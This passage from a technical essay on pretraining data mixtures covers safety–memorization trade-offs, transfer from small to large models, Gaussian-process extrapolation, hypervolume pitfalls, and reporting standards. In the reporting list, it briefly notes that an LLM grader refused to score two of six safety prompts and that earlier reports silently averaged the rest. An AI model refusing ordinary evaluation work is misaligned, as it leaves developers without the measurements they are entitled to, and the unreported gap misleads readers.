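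Harmlessness is the percentage of 150 test pairs in which the model gave the harmless answer the higher probability. Memorization is the average log-probability per token of the hidden end of an invented identifier, so a more negative value is better. The table gives averages over five seeds for the 270-million-parameter model and three for the two-billion-parameter model, with standard deviations for harmlessness.

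| Privacy pairs | 270M: harmlessness | 270M: memorization | 2B: harmlessness | 2B: memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.1 ± 2.0 | −7.95 | 44.4 ± 0.8 | −7.35 |
| 21% | 44.1 ± 1.7 | −9.49 | 43.1 ± 1.7 | −11.76 |
| 35% | 43.6 ± 0.8 | −9.71 | 43.1 ± 0.8 | −12.62 |
| 52% | 42.7 ± 0.7 | −10.64 | 48.9 ± 7.3 | −31.91 |

In the smaller model, harmlessness fell steadily as the share of privacy pairs rose, while memorization improved. All four mixtures are therefore on the frontier for these two objectives. In the larger model, the 52% mixture has the best average on both objectives, so it dominates the other three.

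The decline in the smaller model is more than three standard errors, so it is probably real. The larger model's rise of 4.5 points is only about one standard error, because results varied widely across its three seeds. The small model's steady decline did not reappear in the larger model, but we can't conclude that the trade-off reverses with size. Yang and colleagues also caution that this is not a controlled scaling study, since the models come from different generations and only the larger one had its parameters compressed to four bits.

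Good transfer on loss doesn't show that a frontier estimated with proxies will hold at full size. The rank correlations of 0.896 in Olmix and 0.975 in Mao and Du's analysis are for loss, and neither study tested a safety score. Suppose the ranking by loss carries over perfectly to the large model, but the toxicity ranking is right for only 60% of pairs. Then a mixture that dominates another among the proxies has only a 60% chance of dominating it at full size. The size of an effect can also change with scale. Rathi and Radford's filtering, for example, worked better on larger models.

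A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio helps indicate whether its rankings will transfer to larger models. Heineman and colleagues calculate it by dividing the gap between the best and worst models' scores by the typical variation between late checkpoints, with both expressed relative to the mean score. If toxicity ranges from 0.10 to 0.20 across proxy models and varies by 0.01 between checkpoints, the ratio is about 10. Across their benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked pairs of training datasets in the same order as one-billion-parameter models did.

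Even when the ratio is high, behaviour may still change with model size. Training several mixtures at two model sizes and correlating their safety scores between the sizes tests this directly. With only six mixtures, the rank correlation must be at least about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

### Modelling the uncertainty of extrapolation

Most surrogates give a single prediction for the large model. *Data Mixture Optimization* (Yen, Siah and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian process whose uncertainty depends on how different the earlier runs were from the target in mixture, model size and number of training steps. It multiplies the correlation formula that ADMIRE-BayesOpt uses for differences in mixture by two similar terms for differences in size and steps. A noise-free small run that has a correlation of 0.9 with the full-size result lowers the standard deviation of the prediction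 by 56%, because √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. With a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 13%. The method chooses the mixture, model size and number of steps for the next run together, to maximize expected improvement per unit of compute.

To test whether small runs help predict the results of larger ones, Yen and colleagues trained 472 models with 20 million to one billion parameters on random mixtures of five SlimPajama domains. They fitted a small neural network to half of the one-billion-parameter runs and used it to predict the rest. For validation loss on seven kinds of text, R² was between 0.66 and 0.86. Adding the 700-million-parameter runs raised it to between 0.92 and 0.99, but adding all the smaller models hardly changed it. Predictions of accuracy on three benchmarks were already good and improved only slightly. A developer might therefore get more from a few intermediate-size runs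 than from many more tiny ones.

The predicted best mixture for loss on arXiv papers also changed with model size. In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the relative merits of mixtures can change with model size and the amount of data.

Yen and colleagues then tested the search on a simulator, a neural network fitted to 422 of the runs. Their method found the best configuration 2.6 to 3.3 times as fast as random search and Hyperband, which stops unpromising runs early. Both alternatives trained only models of the target size, so the speedup mainly shows that small models are useful. It doesn't show that modelling the uncertainty works better than fitting an ordinary regression to the small models' results. The training length is unclear, since the description of the data gives 196 steps per run but the budget calculation implies 20,000.

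They optimized one metric at a time, and none of the metrics measured safety. The natural extension to a frontier is to fit one Gaussian process per objective, draw plausible outcomes at the target size, and compute the probability that each mixture is undominated. If the small runs are weak predictors of toxicity in large models, these probabilities will be far from both 0 and 1, a sign that the developer needs a larger run.

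### Comparing two frontiers by hypervolume

Hypervolume is the usual score for comparing frontiers from two search methods, but the ranking can depend on the reference point. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives an example with two objectives, both to be minimized. Frontier A has the points (0, 5) and (5, 0), and frontier B has (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1).

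| Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 11 | 19 |
| (11, 11) | 96 | 94 |

Moving the reference point outward adds long strips of area beside the ends of each frontier. Frontier A reaches further towards zero on both objectives, so its strips are wider. Moving the reference point outward therefore shifts the advantage from methods that find compromises to methods that find extreme mixtures.

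The scale of an objective can also affect how hypervolume ranks sets. Guerreiro and colleagues note that multiplying an objective by a constant doesn't change the ranking. For example, recording toxicity in percent multiplies every hypervolume by 100, if the reference point is converted too. But a logarithmic scale can reverse the ranking. Suppose one method finds a single mixture with a loss of 2.6 and a toxicity of 0.02, and another finds one with 2.5 and 0.08. Neither mixture dominates the other on either scale. With the reference point at (3.0, 0.40), their hypervolumes are 0.152 and 0.160, so the second method ranks higher. If we replace toxicity with its base-10 logarithm, the hypervolumes become 0.52 and 0.35, and the first method ranks higher.

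*Common pitfalls to avoid while using multiobjective optimization in machine learning* (2024) points out that a logarithmic scale can change a frontier's apparent shape. A dent in a plot may therefore come from the axis scale.

*Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* (2023) suggests setting the reference point at unacceptably bad scores, but not so bad that the hypervolume becomes hard to interpret. For safety, the reference point could be the highest toxicity at which the developer would consider releasing a model. A useful check is to recompute the hypervolume with a second reasonable reference point and see whether the ranking changes.

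### What to report

A published frontier should come with enough information for someone else to recompute it under different assumptions:

- Every run, including the dominated ones, with its mixture and its score on each objective. A dominated mixture may join the frontier under another safety measure, and readers need to know how many candidates the developer tried to judge how much luck the selection involved.
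- The number of seeds per mixture, with the result for each seed. If the developer repeated only the promising mixtures, the report should say so.
- The exact definition of each metric, including the prompts, sampling settings, scorer, any threshold, and the stage of training at which the developer measured it. The number of answers scored also matters. In a separate test of Manacá, the language model that graded the answers refused to score two of the six safety prompts, and earlier reports averaged the other four without mentioning this.
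- Confidence intervals for the scores and each mixture's probability of being undominated, with a note of whether they include differences between training runs. Any hypervolume needs its reference point and scale.
- A confirming run at a larger size, with the predictions recorded beforehand. Two mixtures from different parts of the frontier and one that they should dominate would test both the trade-off and the dominance. Wang and colleagues argue for comparing datasets with training settings tuned to each, so the developer should at least tune the learning rate separately for each mixture.
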